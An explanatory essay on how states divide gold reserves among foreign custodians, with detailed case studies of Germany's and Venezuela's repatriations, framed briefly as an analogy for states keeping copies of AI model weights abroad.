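# How states spread gold reserves among custodians, and what this implies for keeping copies of AI models in several countries

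## How states keep gold with foreign custodians

Central banks hold gold as part of their reserves, the foreign currency and metal that a state can draw on when it can't use its own money. Many keep some of their gold abroad, in another central bank's vault. The institution that holds the bars is the custodian, and the state or central bank that owns them is the depositor. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the arm of the US central bank that works with foreign governments, is the world's largest gold custodian, followed by the Bank of England.

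A state wants its gold to be safe, available in a crisis, and beyond the control of any one foreign government. No single vault offers all three. Gold at home is free of foreign control, but an invader can capture it and it is far from buyers. Gold in London is close to buyers but subject to British law. *The custody question* (2026), an article by Steven Feldman for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking, points out that states buy gold partly to depend less on any single state, yet place most of what they keep abroad with one of two states. Feldman would like central banks to consider private vaults in several countries, a proposal close to his own business, since his company runs a trading platform for precious metals. He admits that central banks have little precedent for using such vaults.

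For roughly a century, states have had to decide where to keep their gold and with whom. Some governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists of model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Users often do not have the weights and instead send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. The developer, or the government whose law binds it, can end this service. The cut-off of two AI models in 2026 made that worry concrete. A state that relies on a foreign model may therefore want a copy of the weights in a place that the supplier's government does not control, and must then decide where to keep it and with whom.

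### Why so much gold lies in New York and London

Foreign central banks began storing gold at the Bank of England in the first decades of the twentieth century, according to *As Safe as the Bank of England*, from the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), the London gold market's trade body. LBMA's *Bank of England Gold Vault* explains that continental governments saw Britain as an island with a long history of stability, and that London was already the centre of the gold trade. Ma (2026) writes in *Europe sent its gold to the U.S. for safe keeping* that much of the foreign gold in New York arrived during and after the Second World War because governments were looking for somewhere out of danger.

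West Germany built its gold reserve through trade, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. It had no gold in 1945, so wartime safety cannot explain the reserve. Under the Bretton Woods agreement, which 44 states signed in 1944, member currencies had fixed exchange rates against the dollar, and the US central bank had to exchange other members' dollars for gold at $35 per troy ounce (about 31 grams). A country that exported more than it imported accumulated dollars and could turn them into gold. The European Payments Union, a clearing system of the 1950s, was a second channel. It offset members' surpluses and deficits against each other, and members had to settle a growing share of the remainder in gold or dollars. West Germany was in surplus from 1951 and received 48.7 million ounces (about 1,500 tonnes) before the union dissolved in 1958. Its whole reserve grew from 0.79 million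 ounces at the end of 1951 to 129.69 million (about 4,000 tonnes) at the end of 1968.

The Bundesbank received nearly all of this gold in vaults in New York, London and Paris, and left it there. Wrzesniok-Rossbach, in *The Deutsche Bundesbank and its Gold*, gives two reasons why this made sense at the time. The Bundesbank might have needed the gold in those cities for further payments to other central banks. Frankfurt was also a risky place to store gold, because troops of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could have reached the city within two days if war had broken out. Until shortly before 2000, the Bundesbank held only 77 tonnes in its vaults in Germany.

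Politics may also have played a part. In 1967 the Bundesbank's president, Karl Blessing, promised the US central bank in writing that Germany would stop converting dollars into gold. *Germany Gold Reserves*, a history of the reserve by the bullion dealer BullionStar, says people often cite that letter as one reason German gold stayed in New York. But the letter supports that explanation only indirectly, because the promise was about acquiring more gold and did not oblige Germany to leave its existing bars in New York.

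The New York vault's holdings peaked at over 12,000 tons in 1973, according to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, and are now about half that. The United States had stopped converting dollars into gold by 1973, and the Warsaw Pact was gone by the 1990s, but states still keep gold abroad for access to the market, above all in London. In the World Gold Council's *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026), a survey of central banks by the gold industry's association, 57% of respondents stored gold at the Bank of England and 49% stored at least some at home. The London figure had been 64% a year earlier, and the New York Fed's share fell from 17% to 14%, according to Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months*. The share storing gold at home also fell, from 59%, while the share that declined to answer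 rose from 8% to 20%, so some of the apparent movement away from foreign vaults is probably due to non-response.

### Bars, accounts and orders

What a depositor owns depends on the type of account. Allocated gold consists of specific bars that belong to the depositor, and the custodian lists each bar's number, weight and purity. An unallocated account gives the depositor only a claim on a bank for a quantity of gold. If the bank fails, the depositor becomes one of its creditors, whereas an owner of allocated bars can in principle collect them. Even so, probably more than 90% of wholesale trades clear through unallocated accounts, according to LBMA's *A Guide to the Loco London Precious Metals Market*. Traders use these accounts because bars differ in weight, and someone who wants exactly 10,000 ounces cannot make up that amount from whole bars.

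Central banks that keep gold at the Bank of England hold it in allocated accounts. The Bank's *Gold* explains that the depositor keeps title to specific bars and that the gold stays off the custodian's balance sheet. The Bank created these accounts because many early depositors' own national laws did not let them give up ownership of the particular bars in their reserves. The New York Fed applies the same principle. Under the 2015 terms in its *Gold Custody*, a depositor may withdraw only the bars that it placed there or that another depositor has transferred to it.

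A bar must also meet the London Good Delivery standard before anyone can use it to settle a trade in the London wholesale market. As of 2017, the LBMA required a bar to contain between 350 and 430 fine troy ounces of gold (a typical bar weighs about 12.5 kilograms), to be at least 995 parts per thousand pure, and to carry a serial number, a year and the stamp of a refiner on its approved list. The Bank of England accepts only bars that meet this standard. The New York Fed accepts others too, so a depositor may own gold there that can't be used to settle a London trade until a refiner recasts it. Swiss refiners recast some of the bars that Germany later brought to Frankfurt. In the World Gold Council survey, 21% of central banks had considered upgrading their own bars in this way.

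To take gold out of New York, a depositor agrees a date with the New York Fed. At least three business days before that date, it sends an order, either through SWIFT, the secure messaging network that banks use, or in a letter signed by an authorised official. The order names the recipient, the armoured carrier and the approximate amount. The New York Fed then picks bars that match the order and asks the depositor to approve them. The depositor arranges the transport and bears the risk from the moment the carrier signs for the load.

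In practice, tradability means how quickly a depositor can sell, swap or pledge gold in a given vault. When gold is sold in London, the bars stay on their shelves and the Bank of England changes the owner's name in its records, on the same day if necessary, as Victoria Cleland, the Bank's executive then responsible for the vaults, told Crowell (2019), in *The Bank's Golden Evolution*. In New York, staff carry the bars from one owner's compartment to another's, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Guardian and custodian* (2014) describes, and both parties must give two business days' notice. This delay matters much less than who else has an account. Several commercial banks that trade gold hold accounts at the Bank of England, so a central bank can sell to them directly, or swap gold for cash and agree to reverse the exchange later. The New York vault admits no private firms, so a depositor there must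 find another official buyer or ship the metal out.

Storage itself is cheap. The New York Fed generally recovers its costs by requiring each depositor to keep a minimum balance of uninvested cash. It also charges small handling fees, which in 2015 were $2.70 for each standard bar deposited and $1.75 for each one withdrawn. At those rates, withdrawing a hundred tonnes, or about 8,000 bars, would cost about $14,000. The same amount of gold was worth nearly €12 billion at the price the Bundesbank used for its accounts at the end of 2025. Commercial vaults tend to charge a percentage of the gold's value instead, and the LBMA guide gives an example of 0.25% a year. Owners of allocated metal normally have to arrange their own insurance.

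Depositors may also inspect their gold. At the Bank of England, they choose a sample of their bars to see in person. The New York Fed agrees the scope of each visit in writing, and can open compartments, check markings and weigh bars in front of the depositor's staff. Afterwards it seals the compartment and, on request, will normally give 30 days' notice before breaking the seal, though it reserves the right to enter at any time. It does not test the purity of the bars it receives. How much reassurance inspections provide depends on whether depositors use them. According to BullionStar, Germany's federal auditors found in 2012 that the Bundesbank had never physically verified its gold abroad and had relied on written confirmations from the custodians.

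### What can go wrong

Theft has been the least of the dangers at the big vaults. Cleland told Crowell that nobody had stolen gold from the Bank of England in its 325 years. According to one story, a sewer worker got into the vault through an old drain in 1836, but he had invited the directors to meet him there and took nothing, and the Bank gave him £800. Missing or substandard bars are harder to rule out, because a custodian cannot vouch for purity it has not tested, and a depositor that never inspects its gold will not discover a problem. The auditors complained about a lack of such checks on Germany's gold, but they did not find that any was missing.

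Storing gold at home removes the need to trust a foreign custodian but brings back the risk of losing it in an invasion. It also makes the gold slower to sell. Feldman describes it in the OMFIF article as "secure in peacetime and slow to deploy in a crisis". The international market may not accept delivery at a national vault, so the owner may have to move the bars to a trading centre first, quite possibly during the emergency that made it want to sell.

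Depositors also face dangers from the custodian, and more from its government. Before any transaction, the Bank of England checks that the person giving the order is authorised to give it and that the order complies with sanctions, and either check can block the transaction.

The check on authority becomes political when two groups claim to govern the same country. The custodian then deals with whichever group its own government recognises as speaking for the state. This is how Venezuela's gold became stuck in London from 2018. *Economic Sanctions and the Law of Central Bank Immunity in the United States* (Ostrander, 2023), by the New York Fed's general counsel, describes the procedure in American law. A representative whom the US Secretary of State recognises, usually the country's ambassador, first certifies which individuals may dispose of the foreign central bank's property. The Secretary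 then certifies the same individuals to the New York Fed. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, two people certified in this way ordered the transfer of $3.5 billion from the Afghan central bank's account to a new fund in Switzerland, without giving the men who controlled the bank's offices in Kabul any say.

The check on sanctions can lead to a freeze, in which a government order or a custodian's refusal stops the depositor from using the asset but doesn't change who owns it. Only gold held outside the sanctioning country offers any protection against this, despite gold's reputation, as Weiss (2026) points out in *Gold Reserve Relocations*, a research note from the US central bank. Russia, worried about American sanctions, keeps its gold at home and cut its dollar holdings during the 2010s. Turkey brought gold back from the United States and Britain in 2018 and also cut its dollar holdings.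 Germany, the Netherlands and France took gold out of New York too, but kept most of their foreign currency in dollars, according to the extracts from Weiss in Hoffman (2026), *Gold reserve repatriations don’t mean central banks are de-dollarizing*. The US government can freeze dollars as easily as gold, so these three countries either did not much fear a freeze or thought the dollar was worth the risk.

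### Immunity from courts, and freezes by governments

International law gives central bank property unusual protection, though mainly against courts. The legal scholar Ingrid Brunk notes in *Central Bank Immunity, Sanctions, and Sovereign Wealth Funds* that states have lost some of their immunity from lawsuits abroad, while the protection of central bank assets from seizure by creditors has tended to grow. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 shields property that a foreign central bank holds "for its own account" from attachment and execution, the procedures by which a court takes a debtor's assets to satisfy a claim. Congress feared that foreign central banks would otherwise hesitate to keep reserves in the country. In 2011, an appeals court applied this protection to stop investors with unpaid Argentine bonds from taking the Argentine central bank's money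 at the New York Fed, reversing a lower court that had allowed it.

Despite this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block any dealings in a foreign state's property, including central bank reserves. The act permits confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, so Congress had to pass a separate law in April 2024 to let the President seize Russian state assets.

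A freeze can even weaken a deposit's legal protection against private creditors. A 2002 American law applies to people who have won a terrorism judgment against a state that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism. They can collect compensation from that state's "blocked assets", which are those the US government has frozen, despite central bank immunity. Ostrander reports that in 2016 a New York court used this law to hand over money that Sudan's central bank held at the New York Fed.

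Scholars disagree about whether international law limits government freezes at all. One view is that immunity protects the equality of states, so it would be odd if a minister could do without a trial what a judge may not do after one. The other is that immunity restricts only courts. Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, notes that the main treaties mention only judicial measures, and calls the question "finely balanced". He adds that the freeze of Russia's reserves was almost certainly lawful anyway as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach. Janig (2025), in *State Immunity from Non-Judicial Measures of Constraint*, reads state practice differently and finds that customary law does contain such an immunity, but a looser one that gives weight to the freezing state's own public policy. Even on Janig's reading, a depositor could argue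 that a freeze was unlawful but could not be sure of winning.

Russia's central bank is now making that argument. In March 2026 it announced a suit in one of the European Union's two main courts against the decision to keep about €210 billion of Russian state assets frozen indefinitely, citing sovereign immunity among other grounds, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. By then the bank had been unable to use the money for four years.

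## Germany, 2013–2017: half the gold brought to Frankfurt

German politicians began arguing over the bookkeeping of the country's gold in 2010, when nobody was threatening to freeze it. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the German parliament, the Bundestag, asked how often Bundesbank staff looked at the bars in New York and when they had last done so. The government replied in the Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2010) that staff had entered and viewed the vault on 11 June 2007, with two New York Fed employees responsible for the keys, and had received written confirmation of the German holding. A month later, in *Schriftliche Fragen* (2011), Gauweiler asked whether a visit in which nobody counted or listed the bars could satisfy the law on stocktaking.

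The visit may have been even more limited than the government's answer suggests. The magazine Der Spiegel reported that the 2007 team got no further than an anteroom and that auditors who came in May 2011 saw only one of nine compartments opened, according to *Germans demand bullion back* on the trade site MINING.COM. The Bundesbank later denied that the Americans had ever obstructed it.

Ministers could not order a fuller check because German law lets the Bundesbank manage its reserves without government instructions, as the government told the Bundestag (2012). But the Federal Court of Auditors reviews the Bundesbank's annual accounts and reports to parliament, and Gauweiler persuaded it to carry out a special audit. It finished its report on 25 September 2012. According to Gauweiler (2013), in *MdB Dr. Gauweiler zur morgigen Pressekonferenz der Bundesbank in Sachen Gold*, the auditors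 found that the Bundesbank had not verified the existence, number, quality or weight of its bars abroad in the way the law required, and they objected to the large share it kept outside Germany.

*Tracing treasures*, from Germany's international broadcaster DW, reports that the auditors trusted the foreign central banks holding the gold but still wanted stricter controls.

The Bundesbank replied that its methods were lawful and that other central banks did not do the kind of audit the Court wanted. Each custodian confirmed every year how many troy ounces it held. Outside auditors had always approved accounts based on those confirmations, and the Court itself had reviewed the accounts since 2002 without finding fault. The Bundesbank added that how much checking was needed depended partly on the custodian's integrity, which it thought beyond doubt. This last argument was weak because the confirmations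 came from the custodians themselves, so they could reassure only people who already trusted them.

A campaign called "bring home our gold" started in May 2012 with the support of some economists, industry leaders and a few members of parliament, and about 10,000 people had signed up online by October, according to the Associated Press (2012). The euro area was in a debt crisis, and FXStreet (2013) attributes much of the pressure to fears for the euro. James Turk, a precious metals commentator outside the campaign, went further and claimed that Germany's gold was already gone because central banks had leased it into the market. The Bundesbank made such claims easier to believe by having parts of the auditors' report blacked out before members of parliament received it, saying those parts might reveal its custodians' secrets. Even so, the opposition was not united against the Bundesbank. Priska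 Hinz, who led for the Greens on the budget committee, said she had no doubts about the foreign central banks.

### What the Bundesbank disclosed in 2012

In October 2012 the Bundesbank published for the first time how many tonnes of gold it kept in each place. New York held 1,536 tonnes, Frankfurt 1,036, London 450 and Paris 374. Carl-Ludwig Thiele, the executive board member who spoke for the bank on gold, gave these figures to the news agency dpa in an interview that MINING.COM reprinted in *‘We had nothing but the best of experiences with our partners’*.

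The audit also revealed an earlier withdrawal that the Bundesbank had never announced. Evans-Pritchard (2012), in *Bundesbank slashed London gold holdings in mystery move*, reported that the Bundesbank had taken about two thirds of its London gold out of the Bank of England soon after the launch of the euro. Thiele put the amount at 930 tonnes, while Macleod, in *Gold reserve mysteries*, a commentary for a bullion dealer, gives 940. Thiele said that the Bundesbank had inspected all of it in Frankfurt, had some recast to the current standard, and found that "not one gram was missing".

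This earlier move was larger than the one that made headlines in 2013. It supplied roughly nine tenths of the gold that Frankfurt held in 2012. But the Bundesbank had carried it out quietly, so it did nothing for public confidence. In 2012, many of the people who wanted the gold returned to Germany can't have known that more than 900 tonnes had already been returned.

### The plan of January 2013

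In response to the auditors, the Bundesbank first promised to bring 150 tonnes of gold from New York over three years, melt the bars and test them. On 16 January 2013 it replaced this with a much larger plan, which it presented to about 70 journalists (Bundesbank, 2013). It would keep half of the reserve in Frankfurt by 2020, by moving 300 tonnes there from New York and all 374 tonnes from Paris. The gold in London would stay there.

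Thiele gave two purposes for the reserve, which explain why half was kept in Frankfurt and half abroad. Gold at home builds public confidence, while gold at a foreign trading centre can be exchanged quickly for foreign currency. Before the euro, the Bundesbank might have needed gold in Paris for the second purpose, but France and Germany now shared a currency.

The table shows the reserve before the plan, after it and at the end of 2025, using Bundesbank figures. The total shrinks slightly because the Bundesbank sells a little gold to the federal government each year for collectors' coins.

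| Vault | End of 2012 | August 2017 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 1,036 t (31%) | 1,710 t (51%) | 1,710 t (51%) |
| New York | 1,536 t (45%) | 1,236 t (37%) | 1,236 t (37%) |
| London | 445 t (13%) | 432 t (13%) | 404 t (12%) |
| Paris | 374 t (11%) | none | none |
| Total | 3,391 t | 3,378 t | 3,350 t |

Cost does not seem to have driven the decision. The Bank of England charged the Bundesbank about €550,000 a year to store its gold, according to the International Herald Tribune's *Germany Will Cart Home Some of Its Buried Treasure* (2013). The London gold was then worth €18 billion, so the annual fee was about 0.003% of its value. Space mattered more. Thiele (2017) mentions in *Transparency* that the Bundesbank had room in its Frankfurt vaults, and that the end of the Cold War had removed the old reason for keeping gold out of Germany.

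The case for leaving so much in New York is harder to follow. Gold trades mainly in London, as Macleod objected at the time, and the Bundesbank could not simply sell its New York bars to a trading bank. But Thiele told dpa that in a crisis the Bundesbank could borrow dollars from the US central bank by pledging its New York gold, and get pounds from the Bank of England in the same way.

That would help in a banking panic, when dollars run short everywhere and the Americans want to help, but not in a quarrel with the United States, because the lender would then be the opponent. The argument for New York therefore assumes a friendly American government, and in 2013 hardly anyone at the Bundesbank or in the German government seems to have questioned that assumption. An analyst at Commerzbank, a large German bank, did tell DW at the time that he found Thiele's case for storage abroad unconvincing.

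Gauweiler did not get what he had asked for either. The day before the press conference, he had called for a timetable to bring back at least most of the gold held abroad, but the plan covered 674 of those 2,355 tonnes, or about 29%.

### Moving the bars

The transfers went slowly in the first year. By the end of 2013 the Bundesbank had received 32 tonnes from Paris and only five from New York. It said the preparations had taken a long time because the contracts were long and detailed. Figures the Bundesbank (2017) published at the end of the programme show that the pace then picked up.

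| Tonnes reaching Frankfurt | New York gold | Paris gold | Both | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 | 32 | 37 | 37 |
| 2014 | 85 | 35 | 120 | 157 |
| 2015 | 99 | 111 | 210 | 367 |
| 2016 | 111 | 105 | 216 | 583 |
| 2017 | none | 91 | 91 | 674 |
| All years | 300 | 374 | 674 | |

The last bars left New York in 2016 and Paris in 2017, about three years ahead of schedule. The operation moved 53,780 bars and cost €7.7 million, including the recasting, according to Thiele's slides (2017). That is about €143 a bar, or less than 0.03% of the gold's value at the end of 2012. To protect its staff and the gold, the Bundesbank has never disclosed the routes or vehicles it used.

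Macleod had already taken the seven-year timetable as a sign that the gold did not exist, and to people who shared that view, the first shipment of only five tonnes seemed to prove it. The Bundesbank then added to the suspicion by having bars from New York melted down. In early 2014 the business newspaper Handelsblatt asked Thiele why he had not kept the original bars to show to sceptics. MINING.COM excerpted the interview in *Buba explains why US only gave Germany back 5 tonnes of gold* (2014).

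Thiele answered that some of the bars dated from before the Second World War and had to be recast to meet the modern standard. The Bundesbank's internal auditors had checked the bar numbers in New York against their own lists before the gold left, and independent experts had watched the melting at refineries in Europe. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks, helped with the shipments from New York and with spot checks. This is reasonable evidence for anyone who accepts the Bundesbank's word. But Handelsblatt's question was fair, because the melting destroyed the stamps and numbers an outsider would have wanted to see.

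The Bundesbank had about 50 tonnes recast in 2014 (Bundesbank 2015) and 55 tonnes (4,402 bars) over the whole programme. The difference is about the size of the 2013 shipment, five tonnes, so that entire shipment probably went to the refinery. With only 55 tonnes recast, more than four fifths of the New York gold reached Frankfurt in its original bars.

In Frankfurt, staff inspected every bar. At the January 2013 press conference, the Bundesbank had shown journalists how it tests gold. Staff first weigh a bar to a thousandth of a gram. An X-ray then identifies the metals at the surface, but a bar with a thick gold skin over a cheaper metal could pass that test, so staff also use ultrasound to check that the material is the same throughout. The Bundesbank reported no irregularities in the weight, purity or authenticity of any bar that arrived.

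The later deliveries were better evidence against the sceptics than Thiele's interviews were. A custodian that had secretly sold or lent out the gold would have had trouble handing over 85, 99 and then 111 tonnes in successive years, and no reason to help the Bundesbank finish early.

Checks on the returned bars prove less about the gold that stayed behind. The New York Fed normally picks the bars for a withdrawal itself, so the 300 tonnes were not a random sample. For the bars still in New York and London, the Bundesbank relies on its custodians' confirmations and visits by its own staff. BullionStar notes that nobody has published an independent physical count.

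In October 2015 the Bundesbank published a list of all its gold bars, which few central banks had done before. The list covers about 270,000 bars on some 2,400 pages and gives the location, weight and purity of each. Critics welcomed it but found it hard to use as proof. For most bars it gives the Bundesbank's own inventory number instead of the one the refiner stamped on the metal, and it leaves out the refiner and the year of casting. Without these details, an outsider can't compare it with other lists to make sure that each bar appears only once.

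Peter Boehringer led the campaign to bring the gold home. In 2014, according to BullionStar's *Bundesbank Attempts to Subdue Gold Repatriation Concerns*, he wanted not only a list but also a report on a physical audit, signed by a named outside auditor, and the Bundesbank's confirmation that neither it nor its custodians were lending the gold out. He also complained that the 2013 plan had quietly dropped an earlier promise to bring back 150 tonnes within three years. The Bundesbank kept that promise too, having received 189 tonnes from New York by the end of 2015.

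### Distrust or reassurance

Many people read the plan as a sign that Germany distrusted the Americans. In *Bundesbank to pull gold from New York and Paris in watershed moment*, Evans-Pritchard (2013) saw a breakdown of trust between leading central banks, and reported that some gold enthusiasts compared the plan with France's withdrawals under President de Gaulle in the 1960s. The Bundesbank always denied that distrust was the reason. According to *Germany repatriated 37 tons of gold in 2013* (2013), its president, Jens Weidmann, said the decision had nothing to do with the safety of the American and French vaults.

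Such denials are weak evidence, because a depositor leaving 1,236 tonnes in New York would have praised the New York Fed anyway. The tonnages are more informative. The Bundesbank emptied its account in Paris, where hardly anyone claimed that gold was missing, but took only a fifth of its gold out of New York, the target of nearly all the suspicion. Bringing home the Paris gold alone would have raised Frankfurt's share to about 42%. Reaching half took roughly another 300 tonnes, the amount the Bundesbank took from New York. It looks as though the Bundesbank first decided to keep half its gold at home, then calculated how much to take from New York.

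The timetable also suggests that the Bundesbank did not fear losing its gold, since it allowed seven years to move a fifth of it.

The Bundesbank probably did not distrust its custodians, but part of the German public did. In his later account, Thiele lists greater confidence among the German public as the first reason for the transfer, and describes how politicians, auditors and citizens had kept asking where the gold was and whether Germany could get at it. The Bundesbank responded with open days, a film and a gold bar that visitors to its museum can pick up, none of which would have helped against a dishonest custodian.

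The economics journalist Norbert Häring argues in *The power of gold* that the Bundesbank bargained hard with the Americans and that the leaked audit report strengthened its position. With so many rumours about empty vaults, the New York Fed could hardly refuse to give a depositor its gold. The article's title adds that the Bundesbank had to promise to leave 1,200 tons in New York. Such a promise would explain why the withdrawals stopped where they did, but so would the simpler explanation that half the gold was by then in Frankfurt. Outsiders can't tell which is right, since the Bundesbank's contracts with the New York Fed are confidential, according to Thiele. Häring's point about bargaining is plausible even without the promise, because the rumours that embarrassed the Bundesbank also made it harder for the Americans to be slow or difficult.

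### The 1,236 tonnes still in New York

The issue was fairly quiet for some years after 2017, but it came back in 2025 after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Firstpost's *Germany’s gold in America* (2025) reports that in April senior politicians of the centre-right CDU again called for audits of the gold in New York and raised the possibility of bringing it home. By early 2026 the critics also included Green politicians and a former head of research at the Bundesbank. BullionStar reports that they were uneasy about American trade policy and about whether the US central bank would stay independent of the President. Ma writes that German lawmakers who wanted more gold out of the United States also pointed to Trump's hostility towards Europe and his threats to seize Greenland.

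The value at stake in New York has grown with the price of gold. According to the Bundesbank's accounts, its gold there was worth €145.8 billion at the end of 2025, up from €99.8 billion a year earlier, because the price had risen by 46% while the quantity stayed the same. At the end of 2012, when the Bundesbank had 300 tonnes more there, the gold was worth €62.3 billion.

The worry has also changed. In 2012 people asked whether the bars existed, which a count could have settled. The newer fear is that an American government won't let Germany have them. Inspections can't address that fear, and neither can the record of 2013–2016, because the New York Fed released 300 tonnes when the American and German governments had no quarrel. The audits that some politicians now ask for would therefore address the old worry better than the new one.

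The Bundesbank has not changed its position. Its president, Joachim Nagel, has repeatedly said that there is "no cause for concern" and called the New York Fed a trustworthy partner, but the critics are mostly worried about the US government. The Bundesbank addresses that worry more directly when it says that the United States would harm itself if it put the confidence of financial markets at risk by threatening the gold. That is a real deterrent, because other governments also keep gold and dollars in America and would notice. But it depends on Washington acting sensibly, which the critics doubt.

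At a conference of the London gold market's trade body in October 2026, Nagel said that sanctions can freeze foreign securities and deposits but not physical gold in a country's own vaults, according to Kitco News' *Central banks aren’t done with gold as geopolitical risks reshape reserves* (2026). He was making the case for gold in general, but his reasoning applies only to the 51% of Germany's gold that is held in Frankfurt.

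If the Bundesbank changed its mind and withdrew its remaining gold from New York, shipping it would take about eleven years at the fastest pace of the last programme, 111 tonnes a year. The Bundesbank chose that pace and could move faster. It brought 930 tonnes from London within about two years, and at that rate it could empty its New York account in under three. It could also avoid shipping by selling the gold in New York and buying gold in Europe, as France did. All of these routes need the New York Fed to carry out Germany's orders until the move is finished, so they are open only while relations are good enough. The Bundesbank's critics can reasonably use this as an argument for starting early. Its defenders can reply that an early withdrawal would give up the option of borrowing dollars against the gold in a crisis that is perhaps more likely than a freeze.

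France emptied its New York account by January 2026, and the Dutch central bank moved gold from New York to London later that year. Germany's 1,236 tonnes were still in New York in October, when wallstreetONLINE's *Deutschland lagert die Hälfte seines Goldes im Ausland* (2026) cited other countries' withdrawals in asking whether Germany was ready for the next crisis. The German government had said early in the year that it was not considering bringing the gold home, and it could not have ordered the Bundesbank to do so.

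## Venezuela, 2011–2012: 160 tonnes flown to Caracas

President Hugo Chávez ordered the central bank's gold brought home in August 2011. The last bars arrived in Caracas five and a half months later, but most of the gold did not stay there long.

When Chávez gave the order, Venezuela owned 365.8 tonnes of gold and kept 211.4 tonnes of it (58%) abroad. The table uses figures from a leaflet on the reserves by Venezuela's central bank.

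| Holder, August 2011 | Tonnes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank's own vaults, Caracas | 154.5 | held at home |
| Bank of England | 99.2 | on deposit |
| JP Morgan | 17.4 | on deposit |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | 11.9 | on deposit |
| Barclays | 45.8 | lent |
| Standard Chartered | 21.8 | lent |
| Bank of Nova Scotia | 8.2 | lent |
| BNP Paribas | 4.0 | lent |
| HSBC | 3.1 | lent |

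Five commercial banks had borrowed about 83 tonnes and paid interest on it. Like the holder of an unallocated account, Venezuela had only a claim on the banks.

*Venezuela's Gold Reserves*, Manly's two-part history for BullionStar, traces this arrangement to 1986, when 85% of the gold was in Caracas and the rest was at the New York Fed. The central bank decided that year to earn an income from its gold, a motive that had little to do with wartime safety. Over the next few years it moved about 90 tonnes to the Bank of England, because borrowers in the London market wanted gold that was already there. By the end of 1992 only 43% of the reserve was still in Venezuela. The New York Fed still held 52 tonnes then, but by 2011 Venezuela had no gold there.

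### Chávez's reasons and his critics' suspicions

The Christian Science Monitor's *Midas touch?* reports that Chávez announced the repatriation together with plans to nationalise gold mining and to move more than $6 billion of other reserves from banks in Britain, Switzerland and elsewhere to countries including China, Russia and Brazil. He wanted to end the "dictatorship" of the dollar. He called the return of the gold a "sovereign" step that would protect the reserves from economic turmoil in the United States and Europe, according to a Reuters report in Stabroek News.

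The argument about turmoil made some sense for the lent gold, since a borrower that failed might not have returned it. But the loans ran for only about a month at a time and were all due in September 2011, so the central bank could have dealt with that risk by calling them in and leaving the bars at the Bank of England. Flying the gold across the Atlantic makes more sense as a political act, or as protection against foreign governments.

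Chávez faced an election in October 2012, and his opponents accused him of planning to sell the gold to pay for his campaign. He mocked them, saying they thought he would take it to the presidential palace and give it to Cuba. The accounts suggest that he did not sell it. Banco Central de Venezuela's *Notas a los estados financieros al 31/12/2011* puts the reserve at 11.76 million ounces, and the bank reported the same figure a year later, after the election.

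Some critics suspected that Chávez feared seizure by foreign companies whose property he had nationalised, while others suspected that China wanted security for its loans. Moving cash to friendly countries would fit a fear of seizure. But a government rushing to escape Western courts would be unlikely to have announced its plan three months before the first flight, or to have left 50 tonnes in London. The China theory is weaker still, because gold in a Caracas vault would be poor security for a lender in Beijing.

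### Twenty-three shipments

Many people in the gold trade doubted that Venezuela could move the gold to Caracas. Traders told the Financial Times that nobody could insure a single aircraft carrying 211 tonnes and that the job might take 40 shipments. A Reuters columnist, in Miningmx's *How to get $12bn of gold to Venezuela*, put the cost at about $400 million. The only precedent the columnist could find was the Spanish government's shipment of 560 tonnes to Moscow in 1936, which had cost 3.3% of the gold's value. The columnist also suggested that the central bank could avoid shipping the gold itself by offering a bar in London plus 2% to anyone who delivered a bar in Caracas.

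Venezuela flew the gold in small loads. The first, five tonnes in ten crates, came by Air France and reached the central bank on 25 November 2011. Some 500 soldiers escorted it from the airport, according to *Chavez calls in troops to move first of 15,000 gold bars*. The central bank's president, Nelson Merentes, then refused to give dates for the other flights until the last one. That flight, by chartered cargo plane, brought 14 tonnes on 30 January 2012. The bank said the process had gone "quickly, safely and efficiently", according to Central Banking's *Venezuela completes repatriation of gold reserves*.

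The 160 tonnes arrived in 23 shipments. The average shipment was seven tonnes, then worth about $380 million. The last plane could have carried 89 tonnes, so weight did not limit the loads. Manly thinks that insurance and the wish to spread risk probably determined their size, and that the bars may have become available only gradually. This is a guess, but it fits the traders' warning, since a loss of $380 million is much easier to insure than one of $12 billion. The pace also picked up. The central bank's accounts imply that about 62 tonnes had arrived by the end of December, which leaves almost 100 for January.

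The first load came from France, although Venezuela stored no gold there. Manly suspects that the banks that had borrowed Venezuelan gold, or the BIS, had to get bars from the French central bank to repay it. This is possible because a borrower owes a quantity of gold, not particular bars. But the gold may only have changed planes in Paris, where Air France has a cargo hub.

A senior official told Reuters at the start that the whole operation would cost no more than $9 million. If that was right, Venezuela paid about 0.1% of the gold's value, a small fraction of what the columnist had predicted. That would still be roughly four times what Germany later paid per tonne, and the $9 million may not include the cost of the soldiers.

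The custodians seem to have released everything Chávez asked for, despite his hostility to the United States. At the end of 2012, Banco Central de Venezuela's *Notas a los estados financieros al 31/12/2012* valued the gold still abroad at the equivalent of about 51 tonnes. Merentes had said that Venezuela would keep roughly that amount abroad for international transactions. But the custodians faced no hard choice in 2011, because their governments recognized Chávez as president and had not frozen Venezuela's reserves.

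### Two months instead of several years

Manly calls Germany's seven-year timetable "laughable" given these flights, and argues that the Bundesbank could have flown its 300 tonnes from New York in four months. He is right that aircraft could have moved the gold that quickly, but this does not show that the Bundesbank was hiding something, which he also suggests.

The Bundesbank chose to move its gold more slowly than in its earlier withdrawal from London, which averaged nearly 40 tonnes a month. Venezuela moved gold at about twice that rate, but for only two months and with the army's help. Chávez also wanted a result before an election, while the Bundesbank had no pressing deadline.

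The condition of the bars also affected how long the transfers took. Venezuela's bars had been in the London market and probably all met the London Good Delivery standard, whereas the Bundesbank had to have some of its New York bars recast and spent time inspecting bars in Frankfurt. If the Venezuelan central bank made similar checks, they did not satisfy its critics. In March 2015 the opposition politician María Corina Machado was still asking for an independent international body to certify the gold.

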